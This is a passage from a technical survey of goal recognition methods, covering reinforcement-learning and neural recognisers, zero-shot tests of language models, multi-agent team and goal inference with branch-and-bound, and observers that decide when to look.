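The planner-based method rarely missed the true goal, but its scores are low because it could not break ties. In block stacking with 10% of the actions visible, it returned an average of 3.6 of the four goals. The comparison is also uneven, because GRAQL received the state in which each action took place and the planner-based method received only the actions. A half-built tower can reveal more about the goal than the last move does. When Amado and colleagues gave MaxUtil only the actions, it still did well on blocks and Hanoi, but on the grid its precision fell to 0.23, about what a random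 pick from four goals would achieve.

They also added noise by forcing the agent to take two bad steps and then continue efficiently from wherever it ended up. This hurt the KL measure most. In block stacking, its F-score averaged 0.67, against 0.81 for the planner-based method and 0.95 for MaxUtil. The planner-based method did best on the grid, so no method was best in both domains.

GRAQL needs a simulator to train in, but not a written model. In these tests, a program built the simulators automatically from ordinary planning models. The experiments therefore show that an observer can recognise goals without consulting a model, which is easier than recognising them in a kitchen that nobody has modelled or simulated.

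GRAQL has to train a new table for each new goal. Amado and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more computation than running a planner once for each goal, so the method is worthwhile only when the same goals come up repeatedly. The tables also work only with a limited number of distinct states. DRACO, the method in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025), replaces the tables with neural networks and can handle continuous movement, but it also trains a new policy for each goal.

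### Learning habits from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning finds efficient behaviour, so an observer that relies on it still assumes the agent is efficient. *GRAIL* avoids this assumption by learning from recordings of agents whose goals are known. It trains one policy per goal to reproduce the recorded actions, then scores each goal by how closely its policy's actions match the observed ones.

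Suppose a person leaves home for either a grocery shop to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Going north first or east first takes equally long to reach the shop, but the person nearly always goes north first to walk through a park. One morning, the person sets off east. An observer that considers only distance finds the shop and the workplace equally likely, while one that has learned the person's habits correctly favours the workplace.

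In a small grid where the agents had consistent preferences of this kind, GRAIL was almost always right, while GRAQL had F-scores between 0.3 and 0.5. When the agents were merely inefficient, GRAIL's F-scores were 0.1 to 0.3 higher than GRAQL's. GRAQL had no recordings to learn from, so these results mostly measure how much it helps to know an agent's habits in advance. They do not show how well GRAIL would recognise the goals of an unfamiliar agent with different habits. Adding a new goal also takes more work than with GRAQL, since the observer needs recordings of agents pursuing it as well as another round of training.

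### From actions straight to goals

A neural network can also learn to map observed actions directly to goals. Most early networks of this kind chose from a fixed list, so a new list of goals required a new network. Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, avoid this with GRNet, a network that predicts the separate facts that make up a goal. GRNet takes a sequence of action names, without the initial state or any description of what the actions do, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every fact that could be part of a goal. A candidate goal's score is the sum of the numbers for its facts.

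Their example has up to 22 blocks, which allows 968 different actions and 506 facts. The observer sees the agent pick up C, stack it on B and pick up F. One candidate goal is a tower with F on C and C on B, and the other has G on H and H on F. The network gives 1.000 to "C on B", 0.017 to "F on C", 0.003 to "H on F" and 0.000 to "G on H". Adding the numbers for each goal gives 1.017 for the first and 0.003 for the second, so the first is chosen. The number for "F on C" is surprisingly low given that the agent has just picked up F, but the first goal needs only to outscore the second. One drawback of adding the numbers is that a candidate containing all the facts of another, plus some more, can never score lower.

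Chiari and colleagues trained a separate GRNet network for each of six domains, using 55,000 examples per domain. With 30% of the actions visible, GRNet identified the true goal in 53% of block-stacking problems, compared with 39% for the landmark method. The figures were 77% and 48% in an air-travel domain, and 72% and 69% in a satellite domain. When the landmark method returned several goals, Chiari and colleagues counted it as correct if the true goal was among them, so the comparison if anything favours landmarks. GRNet took an average of 0.06 seconds per problem, compared with 1.16 for the landmark method. Its accuracy was much the same on plans from a planner that had supplied no training examples, which partly answers the worry about test data from a single kind of planner.

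However, a planner generated the examples, so somebody still had to write a model of each domain. An observer could learn from real records without such a model, but it would need many of them. In the satellite domain, training on a fifth of the data gave an accuracy below 40%, even with 70% of the actions visible.

GRNet needs no new training when the list of candidate goals changes, as long as the new goals consist of facts covered in its training. It can handle a tower that spells a new word with the same 22 blocks, but not a 23rd block, which introduces new facts and actions. Chiari and colleagues leave these to future work.

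### When the list of goals keeps changing

*GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) returns to the kitchen example. A robot has learned to recognise every dish in a recipe book, and then someone adds a recipe. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) splits this problem into three phases. The observer first learns about the environment, then adapts to the current set of goals, and finally infers which goal the agent is pursuing. When the goals change, only adaptation and inference should have to run again, and adaptation has to be quick.

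*ODGR* (2024) introduced the problem and blended the tables of a few base goals into a rough policy for each new goal. Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) point out in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition* that this method worked only in simple grids without obstacles.

GRAML learns to judge whether two paths lead to the same goal, whatever that goal is. Agents trained on a set of base goals first produce many paths. A neural network turns each path into a list of numbers, and training moves lists for the same goal closer together and lists for different goals further apart. The similarity of two paths is e^(−d), where d is the total difference between their lists. Identical lists score 1, and a total difference of 2 gives 0.14. The observer needs only one example path to add a goal. It then assigns a new observation to the goal whose examples are most similar.

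In a car-parking simulation with five new goals, DRACO took ten hours to adapt. A version of GRAML that generates its own example paths took 36 seconds. When an expert supplied the examples, Shamir and Mirsky report an adaptation time of zero, which doesn't count the expert's work. A planner took about 75 seconds per goal to produce the examples.

GRAML adapted faster with little loss of accuracy. When the observer saw complete paths, GRAML was right in 82% of grid problems and GRAQL in 90%. In the parking simulation, GRAML reached 89% and a variant of DRACO 71%. GRAML's main weakness is its choice of base goals. The network may fail to recognise goals in parts of the environment that no training path enters, and Shamir and Mirsky give no method for choosing base goals well.

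Elhadad and Mirsky train a single policy that takes the goal as an input, so one network can act for any destination. In a maze of four rooms, it learned to reach goals anywhere after about 2 million training updates. A policy for one fixed goal needed about 300,000 updates in one run and had still not learned after 2 million in another. Even if each fixed-goal policy needed only 300,000, the general policy would take fewer updates in total for seven or more goals. But this was a preliminary experiment in one maze, and it measured how well the policy reaches goals, not how often an observer using the policy recognises another agent's goal.

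| Method | Trained in advance | Needed for a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| GRAQL, DRACO | One table or policy per goal | A new table or policy |
| GRAIL | One policy per goal, from recordings | New recordings and a new policy |
| GRNet | One network per domain | Nothing, if its facts are already known |
| GRAML | One similarity measure per domain | At least one example path |
| Goal-conditioned policy | One policy per domain | Nothing within the same domain |

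Every method in the table has to start again, or nearly so, when the environment changes. An observer that moves from a kitchen to a car park needs a more general method.

### Language models with no training for the task

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about kitchens, car parks and stacks of blocks. In May 2026, Gusmão and colleagues tested whether this training is enough for goal recognition. They gave the models no examples and no extra training, so a new goal or domain required only a new prompt.

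The prompt had four parts. The first told the model that it was an expert in goal recognition and explained the inputs. The second told it to give each candidate goal a score between 0 and 1 so that the scores added up to 1, return every goal tied for the highest score, and explain its reasoning. The third contained the problem, and the fourth specified the answer format. The language models needed no further training, but someone still had to describe the environment, because the problem included a full planning model of the domain and the initial state.

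The problems came from four domains. Block stacking had about 20 candidate goals per problem, and Campus, a simple domain with short plans, had two. Driverlog, a truck delivery domain, and Dock-Worker Robots, whose plans averaged 52 actions, each had about seven. Gusmão and colleagues compared the models with a landmark method. The table shows accuracy across all four domains, with precision in brackets.

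| Actions visible | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% (39%) | 67% (28%) | 47% (15%) | 44% (16%) |
| 50% | 69% (64%) | 77% (54%) | 45% (32%) | 36% (23%) |
| 100% | 99% (89%) | 97% (94%) | 79% (66%) | 45% (32%) |

A fifth recogniser, the small open model Qwen 3.5-9B, reached only 25% even when given every action, often because it returned no usable answer.

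GPT-OSS had far higher accuracy than landmarks when few actions were visible, but an answer counted as correct if the true goal was anywhere in the returned set. With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS returned an average of 4.9 goals, against 1.3 for landmarks. Random sets of the same sizes would have contained the true goal in about 40% of problems for GPT-OSS and 12% for landmarks. GPT-OSS beat chance, but an observer who had to act on a single goal would have done better with landmarks. In Campus, the extreme case, GPT-4o scored 100% with 10% of the actions visible by returning an average of 1.9 of the two goals.

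GPT-4o made some use of the extra actions, but very little compared with GPT-OSS. Its spread fell from an average of 4.1 goals with 10% of the actions visible to 1.8 with all of them visible, and keeping the same accuracy with fewer goals requires some use of the evidence. Gusmão and colleagues, however, conclude from the flat accuracy that GPT-4o relies on general knowledge and fails to take in new evidence. Part of the improvement comes from the mix of problems, since Campus makes up a larger share of those with every action visible. Without Campus, GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 42% to 39%, while its precision rises from 15% to 26%.

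The models differed most in Dock-Worker Robots, the hardest domain. When every action was visible, GPT-OSS matched the landmark method at 93%, while GPT-5.4 reached 54% and GPT-4o reached 25%.

### Errors in the models' explanations

Gusmão and colleagues also read the explanations, using examples from block stacking. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores or the problem. In one case it wrote that no candidate goal involved the block the agent had just put down, when several did. In another it described the moves of blocks T, R and A, then gave a score of 1 to a tower of M, O and W.

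GPT-5.4 reasoned more carefully but tended to settle on one goal too soon. After seeing a complete plan for a ten-block tower, it misplaced one block when working out the final order and chose the wrong goal. GPT-OSS usually counted how many of each goal's facts were true after the observed actions. This works well at the end of a plan, but partway through, the model can mistake a temporary arrangement for the goal. All the models paid less attention to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first.

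The prompt was partly to blame for some of the errors because it did not mention that actions might be missing from the record. A sequence with gaps can look impossible, as when the agent picks up E and then C though it can hold only one block. Qwen pointed this out in one problem and stopped there. GPT-OSS once gave all 21 goals the same score for a similar reason. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake in one problem where it saw the full plan. The agent had finished a tower of three blocks, but the model guessed that it was still building a taller one, which the prompt did not rule out.

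The explanations are also weak evidence of how the models arrived at their scores, because the answer format put the scores first. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order so that a model would have to commit to its scores before it could rationalise them. But a model can still reason before it begins its answer, and GPT-OSS seems to have done so at length, generating between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem on average. GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900, which leaves few tokens for reasoning beyond those needed to list and score up to 20 goals. The gap between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 may therefore reflect how much each model reasoned in this test more than how capable it is. Long reasoning was not enough by itself, since Qwen generated even more tokens than GPT-OSS and did worst.

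Gusmão and colleagues ran each problem once and report no margins of error. They suggest repeating the test with the models giving their reasoning before their scores, and with disguised names for actions and objects, to see whether GPT-OSS still improves with more evidence when it cannot rely on familiar words. Developers have released stronger models since May 2026, so these four models' scores are a poor guide to what the best current ones can do. A later test should also tell the models that the record may have gaps, and allow each the same amount of reasoning.

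## Recognising the goals of several agents and acting among them

An observer of several agents has to work out which ones are working together and what each team wants. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition*, give the example of two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings. The drones may be surveying the area together, pursuing two separate goals or coordinating an attack. An observer who studied each drone alone could learn where both were going but not which of these they were doing.

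### How the hypotheses multiply

A complete hypothesis now has two parts: a division P of the agents into teams, and a goal for each team. If team k has |𝒢ₖ| candidate goals, the number of hypotheses is

Σ_P Π_k |𝒢ₖ|,

which means multiplying the numbers of goals within each division and then adding up over all the divisions. Both parts grow quickly. There are 15 ways to divide four agents into teams of any size, and 115,975 ways to divide ten.

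Thomas and colleagues' own test has few ways to divide the agents into teams but many possible goals. Four agents work in two teams of two, and each team has its own workspace with seven blocks. There are three ways to pair the agents and two ways to assign the pairs to the workspaces, which makes six divisions. Each team is building a tower of two, three or four blocks in a particular order, so it has 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 candidate goals. This gives 6 × 1,092², or 7,154,784, hypotheses, which the observer has to rank again after every step.

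In *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010) showed that this growth is a serious problem. In their version, the observer has a table of actions, with one column per agent and one row per time step, and a library of team plans, each of which is a smaller table. The task is to find the cover of the large table with the highest total value, using plans from the library so that every observed action belongs to exactly one plan. In their example with four agents, agents 1 and 2 work together for one step, and then agent 4 joins them for the remaining three. Agent 3 works alone throughout, repeating the same two actions.

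They proved that the problem is NP-complete when the number of agents can vary. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case, and none exists unless P = NP. The proof turns a known hard problem, exact cover, into a plan recognition problem. Exact cover is like taking a list of groups of guests willing to share a table and choosing groups from it so that each guest sits at exactly one table. The problem stays NP-complete even if every team has only three members.

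Recognising the plans of a single agent is much easier, because the observer only has to divide one sequence of actions into plans from the library. This takes polynomial time if the library lists every plan in full. *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2015) extends this result to any fixed number of agents. It also shows that when the number of agents can vary, the problem is NP-complete even if the observer sees only one time step, so the difficulty comes from grouping the agents.

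NP-completeness describes the worst cases, and many real problems are easier. The 2010 paper uses branch and bound, a search that builds a solution piece by piece. At each stage the program computes the highest value that any completion could reach and abandons the partial solution if that is below the best complete solution so far. In 2,400 random problems with 20 agents and 100 time steps, this tended to save more computation when there were more possible solutions. *Branch and Price for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee and Kraemer, 2011) goes further by generating the possible matches between plans and actions only as the search needs them, since a full list can be too long to write down.

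More agents also bring more evidence. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, rely on the fact that teammates ideally agree on their joint goals and plans, so evidence about one member's decision is evidence about the others'. Suppose that three agents each make a move that is twice as likely under goal X as under goal Y. An observer who treats them separately has odds of two to one in favour of X for each agent, but one who knows that they form a team can multiply the odds to get eight to one for the team's goal. If the observer is wrong about who is on the team, the same multiplication makes the observer confident because of moves that had nothing to do with the goal.

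### Planning for a group when the record is unreliable

Banerjee and colleagues' methods need a plan library and a complete record of actions. *An AI Planning-Based Approach to the Multi-Agent Plan Recognition Problem* (Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith, 2018) drops both requirements. In one of its domains, truck drivers and hoist operators move crates between depots. A driver has to wait for a hoist operator to load a crate, so an observer who planned for each agent separately would get the timing wrong. The observer sees timed facts, such as the red truck being at depot 1 at 8:00. Some facts are missing from the record, and a faulty sensor may have reported others that were never true.

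They write one planning problem for the whole group, with conditions that limit each agent to the actions it can perform. For every observation they add two artificial actions. "Explain" takes no time and treats the observation as a result of what the agents did. "Discard" ignores the observation but takes a long time, so a planner looking for short plans uses it only when explaining the observation would make the plan even longer. They also add some time to every ordinary action, which makes the planner less likely to add long chains of actions that nobody saw.

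In the tests, each action added extra time equal to the length of the longest action in the domain, and discarding a report took ten times as long. Suppose the longest action takes 10 minutes and the agents act one after another. A 45-minute plan with six actions that discards one report totals 45 + 60 + 100 = 205 minutes. If a 75-minute plan with ten actions explains the report, its total is 75 + 100 = 175 minutes, and the planner accepts the report. If explaining the report takes 105 minutes and 14 actions, the total is 245 minutes, and the planner treats the report as an error.

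Shvo and colleagues compare three ways of turning such plans into probabilities:

- Delta uses Ramírez and Geffner's cost difference, with durations as costs. It cannot discard observations.
- Diverse asks a planner for ten plans that differ from one another and gives more weight to the shorter ones. A goal's probability is the total for its plans, so a goal that none of the ten plans reaches gets nothing.
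- Hybrid finds a few plans for every candidate goal and then weights them in the same way.

With unreliable observations, Delta solved 414 of 836 problems within the 30-minute limit, Diverse solved 563 and Hybrid solved 723. With reliable observations, Delta ranked the true goal first most often on average, but that average covers only the problems it finished. In the planetary rovers domain, it finished 2 of 19, while Hybrid finished all 19. Hybrid is therefore the safer choice for an observer who doesn't know how hard the problem will be.

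The observer names a group of agents, and the program returns the goals that the group's actions serve. It does not work out who is on which team. Shvo and colleagues describe three people cooking, in which Bob makes a salad and cuts all the vegetables, including those for Ann's pasta sauce. If the observer asks about Bob alone, the sauce is still among his possible goals because he helped make it. This is useful for predicting which dishes will be made, but Bob may not care whether there is any sauce.

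Argenta and Doyle (2016), in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition as Planning (MAPRAP)*, used a planner to infer both teams and goals, discarding unlikely hypotheses. A 2017 version works online, handling observations as they arrive. Rieffer-Champlin (2023), in *Team Plan Recognition*, found no other recent online method among the logic-based approaches. Rieffer-Champlin also notes that planner-based methods run out of time more often as the number of agents and actions grows.

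### One policy for every team and goal

Thomas and colleagues' MAGR-BB (Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Branch-and-Bound), published in June 2026, replaces the planner with a learned policy. It builds on GRAQL from the previous section, but training separate tables for 1,092 goals and several possible teams would take far too long, so it trains one neural network instead. The network's input includes the state of the world, the agent about to act, a candidate team, a candidate goal and the actions teammates have already chosen in the same step. It outputs a probability for each action. After training by trial and error on increasingly long towers, the policy completed both teams' goals in 98% of episodes.

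To score a hypothesis, the program keeps the recorded actions fixed and changes only the team and goal in the network's input. Suppose agent 1 clears block b while agent 2 is holding block a. The program uses the network to estimate how likely agent 2's action would be if agents 1 and 2 were a team stacking a on b. It then repeats the estimate with agent 3 as agent 2's partner.

A hypothesis's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all agents and steps. An action with probability 1 leaves the score unchanged, and one with probability 0.5 lowers it by 0.69. An action that is impossible under the hypothesis lowers it by about 23, which penalises the hypothesis heavily without ruling it out. If a team's supposed goal is unfinished when the episode ends, the program subtracts another 2.

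Each team's part of the score depends only on that team and its goal. The total is therefore a simple sum,

S(P, g₁, …, g_K) = S(T₁, g₁) + … + S(T_K, g_K),

where Tₖ is the kth team and gₖ is its goal. For the test with four agents, the program needs 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 team scores per step and can combine them into any of the 7,154,784 hypotheses.

The sum also gives an upper bound for each division, which is the total when every team has its best-scoring goal. Suppose the program keeps the ten best hypotheses. It has already examined the division {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the tenth-best score so far is −11. Under the division {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the best goal for the first pair scores −12 and the best for the second scores −9. No hypothesis under this division can score above −21, so the program discards all 1,192,464 of them at once.

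The bound still holds at the next step because logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so new observations can only lower a score. If the tenth-best score falls to −13, the old bound of −21 still rules out the second division, and the program doesn't need to run the network for it. Within each division it can't rule out, the program sorts each team's goals by score, starts with the best pair and works downwards until no remaining pair can enter the top ten. Thomas and colleagues prove that this gives the same top ten as an exhaustive search, apart from ties.

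### The results with four agents

Thomas and colleagues ran five trajectories at each of four noise levels, where the noise level is the probability that all the agents' actions in a step are random. The table gives the average steps at which the top hypothesis first had the right teams and first had the right goals.

| Chance of a random step | Right teams | Right goals | Length of episode |
|---|---|---|---|
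| 0% | 1.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

By the end of every episode, the top hypothesis was entirely correct. But an observer would have had little time to help or obstruct, because the right goals first ranked top only about one step before the end. One likely reason is that many of the 1,092 towers begin the same way. A team that stacks a on b may be about to stop or may have two more blocks to add. The measure is also lenient, because it records when the right answer first reaches the top, whereas the timeliness measure in the first section requires it to stay there.

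The teams were easier to identify, probably largely because they had separate workspaces. An agent that picks up a block in one workspace almost certainly doesn't belong to the team in the other. Two teams sharing a workspace would be harder to tell apart.

The speed-up was 2.9 times with up to 10% noise and 2.4 times with 20%. This is modest compared with the reduction in complete hypotheses that Thomas and colleagues report, from 7.15 million to ten at the final step, because the exhaustive baseline also uses the 13,104 team scores. Combining the scores takes little computation compared with running the network, and MAGR-BB still had to compute about half of them at low noise and 61% at the highest level.

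The observer can find the single best hypothesis without searching over combinations of goals. Because the scores add, it can pick each team's best goal separately and compare the totals for the six divisions. Larger problems are hard because they have more divisions, so a test with six gives little evidence of how much the bounds would reduce computation with ten agents. Thomas and colleagues treat the results as a proof of concept.

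### When two teams want the same thing

MAGR-BB assumes that one team's score doesn't depend on another team's goal. Thomas and colleagues call such a score non-competitive, and they stress that this is a condition on the score, not on the world. MAGR-BB will therefore still find the highest-scoring hypothesis when teams compete, but that hypothesis may not be the most probable one.

Suppose team 1 wants either an axe, which needs iron, or cloth, which needs grass, while team 2 wants either iron or wood. Of the two iron deposits, one is nearby and the other is far away, next to the grass. An observer sees team 2 heading for the nearby iron and team 1 heading towards the distant iron and grass.

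Without competition, a team that wants an axe goes to the nearby iron nine times in ten, and a team that wants cloth goes to the far side nine times in ten. If a team goes to the far side, a non-competitive score with equal priors gives cloth a probability of 0.9 and the axe 0.1.

But if team 2 is going for the nearby iron, a sensible team 1 that wants an axe will go to the far deposit instead. Suppose team 1 does so nine times in ten, and team 2 heads for the nearby iron nine times in ten if it wants iron and one time in ten if it wants wood. The observer has to weigh the four pairs of goals together.

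| Team 1 wants | Team 2 wants | Likelihood of both moves |
|---|---|---|
| Axe | Iron | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Axe | Wood | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Cloth | Iron | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Cloth | Wood | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

The axe has 0.82 of a total of 1.72, so its probability is 0.48. An observer using the non-competitive score would be 90% sure that the goal is cloth, when the evidence barely favours it. This is the same mistake as in the first section's example of the sidestep in a crowd.

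The damage is limited because the network receives the state of the world as input, so once team 2 has taken the iron, the policy can adjust to the iron being gone. The error arises earlier, while team 1 is responding to what it expects team 2 to do, which is when a prediction is most useful.

Repairing the score would take much more computation, because each team would need a score for every pair of goals, its own and its rival's. That comes to 2 × 1,092² scores for each division and about 14.3 million in all, instead of 13,104. The program could still get an upper bound by giving each team its best score under any goal of the other team, but that bound would be looser and would rule out fewer divisions. Thomas and colleagues leave shared resources to future work, so nobody has measured how often the assumption leads MAGR-BB to the wrong answer.

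### Inferring goals and relationships together

Some goals depend on what another agent wants. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) studies agents whose goal is to help or hinder another agent, such as one trying to get up a hill. An observer cannot judge whether an agent is helping without a hypothesis about what the other agent wants, so such goals violate the non-competitive condition by definition.

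Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, allow for this kind of dependence by modelling how each agent plans around the others. An agent may plan jointly with its teammates, as if one mind controlled the whole team and wanted the highest total reward. It may also predict what certain agents will do, treat those actions as part of the environment, and plan its best response. Combining the two operations produces alliances, such as a pair that cooperates to beat a third agent. The observer computes how likely each agent's moves are under every arrangement and applies Bayes' rule.

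They tested this on a game with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare is worth one point to whoever catches it. A stag is worth 20 points, shared among the hunters who catch it, but at least two have to reach it at the same moment. Thirty-seven people watched nine short scenes and judged which hunters were cooperating. The model's judgements closely followed the average human ones, and a single move was often enough to reveal a team. In one scene, hunter A seems to follow B towards a stag and then turns back for a hare, and both the human judgements and the model's changed. In another, people recognised a partnership sooner than the model did. Giving the model a higher prior for cooperation brought its judgements closer to theirs.

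The observer in this experiment already knew what stags and hares were worth and had to infer only the relationships. Cooperating hunters always converged on the same animal, so a simpler rule based on who is approaching whom might have done well too. Shum and colleagues suggest using environments with doors and buttons, where teammates can help each other from a distance. As they acknowledge, the computation scales poorly with the number of agents, because their method drops the independence assumption that makes MAGR-BB fast.

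Engineers who study driving approach the same problem through game theory. In *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021) look for the objectives that would make the observed behaviour a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. They estimate all the objectives at once, so they can interpret a car's swerve as a response to a neighbouring car.

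This approach usually assumes that the agents know one another's objectives, even though the observer does not. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, show how this assumption can mislead the observer. Two simulated drivers want the same lane, but each is mistaken about which lane the other wants, and both hang back. An observer who assumes that they know each other's objectives concludes that both want to stay in their current lanes. Khan and colleagues' observer also estimates what each driver thinks the other wants. In their simulation, it recovered one of the two mistaken beliefs once a car began to change lanes. It recovered the other only in part, because that belief no longer affected how the drivers behaved after the cars had separated.

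Each such addition gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recordings of several agents, finds one set of rewards that fits the behaviour but does not claim that this is the true set.

### Acting while the others' goals are uncertain

An agent that shares its environment with others must pursue its own goals before it can be certain of theirs. In *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression*, Dann, Yao and colleagues (2023) study an agent that has several goals, with plans for each, and must keep deciding which plan to continue. Earlier programs could take another agent's plans into account only if they were given its goals beforehand. Their program, IGR, infers those goals while it acts.

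The test environment, Craft World, is a grid where two agents gather materials and make things. Mining a gem requires an axe, which takes iron and a stick, and a stick takes wood. Mining gold requires a bridge, which takes iron and wood. In one scenario, the grid has two pieces of iron and two of wood, and one agent wants both gems and gold. Alone, it could make both an axe and a bridge. But the other agent wants gems and will use one piece of each material for its own axe, so the first agent has to choose between them. A program that ignores the other agent may start on a plan it can't finish.

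The recogniser extends GRAQL to agents with more than one goal. Training a table for every combination of n goals would take 2ⁿ tables, or 1,024 for ten goals. Dann and colleagues instead train a network on single goals only and keep every goal that explains the recent actions nearly as well as the best one does. With their settings, they drop a goal when it makes those actions, on average, about 12 times less likely than the best goal does. The weight they give an action halves after about 14 steps.

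This shortcut can make the recogniser miss a true goal for a while if the agent pursues its goals one after another. In one example, the other agent wants an axe, a bridge and a bed. When it picks up iron, which isn't needed for a bed, the recogniser rates the bed as very unlikely. The bed becomes plausible again as the agent moves towards wood. Dann and colleagues argue that such errors often do no harm, because IGR only has to predict the next few actions. A wrong list of goals is good enough if it leads IGR to the same decision as the right one.

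IGR chooses its actions using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures, partly at random, and runs more simulations of the choices that have turned out well so far. In each simulation, the other agent pursues whichever of its inferred goals currently has the highest expected reward, usually the one it can reach soonest. When that goal is complete or out of reach, the agent switches to the next. IGR then picks the plan with the best average result. Goal recognition takes less than a millisecond per decision, compared with about 4.5 seconds for the simulations.

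### How much recognition is worth

Dann and colleagues compared IGR with two similar tree-search programs, one that ignores the other agent and one that is given the other agent's true goals. They used ten scenarios and four kinds of other agent, with 500 random grids for each pairing. Every item made or mined was worth one point. In some scenarios the agents tried to maximise only their own points, in others they tried to raise the joint total, and in the rest each tried to beat the other.

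In all 40 pairings, IGR scored higher than the program that ignores the other agent, by an average of 0.79 points. It scored an average of 0.20 points less than the program that knows the goals. Recognising the goals therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement that knowing them gave. The table shows results for the four scenarios in which agents cared only about their own points, averaged over the four kinds of other agent.

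| Other agent's goals | Candidate goals given to IGR | Ignores the other agent | IGR | Knows the goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | Gem, gold | 2.66 | 3.64 | 4.08 |
| Plank, stick | Cloth, plank, rope, stick | 2.58 | 4.25 | 3.69 |
| Plank, stick | Cloth, plank | 2.63 | 3.59 | 3.63 |
| Stick | Cloth, plank | 2.61 | 3.26 | 4.54 |

The last row has the largest gap between IGR and the program that knows the goals, and accounts for nearly two thirds of the overall difference. In this scenario, the candidate list did not contain the other agent's only goal. IGR still gained something, probably because planks and sticks both need wood, so IGR correctly predicted competition for wood even when it inferred the wrong goal. Without this scenario, the average gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. Across the scenarios, a good candidate list therefore mattered more than any remaining weakness in how IGR chose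 from it.

In the second row, IGR did better than the program that was given the true goals. Knowing the goals can't be a disadvantage in itself, so the difference must come from how the two programs simulate an agent with several goals. IGR assumes that the agent pursues one goal after another, while the other program assumes that it works efficiently towards all of them together. IGR's assumption fitted some of the other agents better. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of knowing the goals with the effect of predicting behaviour from them, and the true loss from not knowing the goals may be more than 0.20 points. Running IGR's own simulations with the true goals would separate the two effects.

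An agent could also skip recognition and assume that the other agent has every candidate goal. Dann and colleagues say that this usually predicts behaviour poorly, but they did not test an agent that does it. The gem scenario suggests why the assumption could fail. An agent that assumed its rival wanted both gems and gold would expect it to need all the iron and wood, when in fact half of each would be left. It is not known how many points the agent would lose through this mistake.

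Craft World also removes uncertainty about how much an agent wants each item, because every item is worth one point to whichever agent wants it. IGR can therefore predict which goal comes next from distance and materials alone. If the other agent cared ten times as much about gold as about gems, it might walk past a gem to reach the gold, and IGR could not predict that from a correct list of its goals alone.

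*Too many cooks* (2020) tests recognition among purely cooperative agents. Its simulated cooks prepare dishes together without communicating, and each infers from the others' movements which part of the recipe they are working on. They completed more of the work in less time than cooks who never updated their beliefs about the others. Adding a third cook made most of the other methods perform worse but did not hurt the cooks who kept updating. But on the simplest recipe in an open kitchen, all the methods did about equally well. Recognition helped when the kitchen forced the cooks to depend on each other, for example by passing ingredients across a counter.

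An agent whose goals are easy to recognise can benefit when working with allies but suffer against rivals. One of the other agents in Craft World was a simple learner that pursued its goals without regard for others, and the program that knew its goals could predict it especially well. In one of the allied scenarios, the learner and this program reached a joint score of 3.94, the highest of any pairing. In one of the adversarial scenarios, the learner's margin was 1.57 points against a rival that ignored it and −0.09 against the program that knew its goals. With the same change of opponent, the margin of the tree-search agent that ignores others fell much less, from 2.05 to 1.70. The learner had no way to make itself harder to predict, and none of the agents in these tests tried to mislead the others.

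## Observers that intervene and agents that know they are watched

Most of the observers described so far take whatever evidence reaches them, and the agents they observe behave as if nobody were watching. But an observer can often move to get a better view, or change the environment so that agents reveal their goals sooner. An agent that knows about the observer can also help or mislead it.

### Deciding when to look

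Watching another agent takes time that the observer could spend on other tasks. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to clean the bathroom, fetch food, and open the right door for the person it assists. The robot would never finish its chores if it followed the person everywhere, but it would have to guess which door to open if it never looked. Amato and Baisero use the term active goal recognition for the problem of balancing watching with the observer's other tasks.

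Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard framework for planning when an agent cannot see the whole state of the world. Each state combines the observer's situation, the other agent's situation and the other agent's goal, which stays fixed. At each step the observer can work on its own task, look at the other agent or act on a guess about the goal. It keeps a probability for every possible state, revises these probabilities after each observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Looking brings no reward itself, so it is worthwhile only if it improves later decisions.

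In one test, the other agent walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors and waits there. At each step the observer can earn 10 points by working, give up 2 points to see where the agent is, or open a door. Opening a door gains 100 points if the agent is waiting at it and loses 100 otherwise. Looking leaves the observer 12 points worse off than working for that step. If the observer knows that the agent is waiting at one of two equally likely doors, opening one at random gains 0 points on average, while looking first and then opening the right one gains 98. Looking in the first few steps is less worthwhile, since the agent is still walking and the observer will have to look again.

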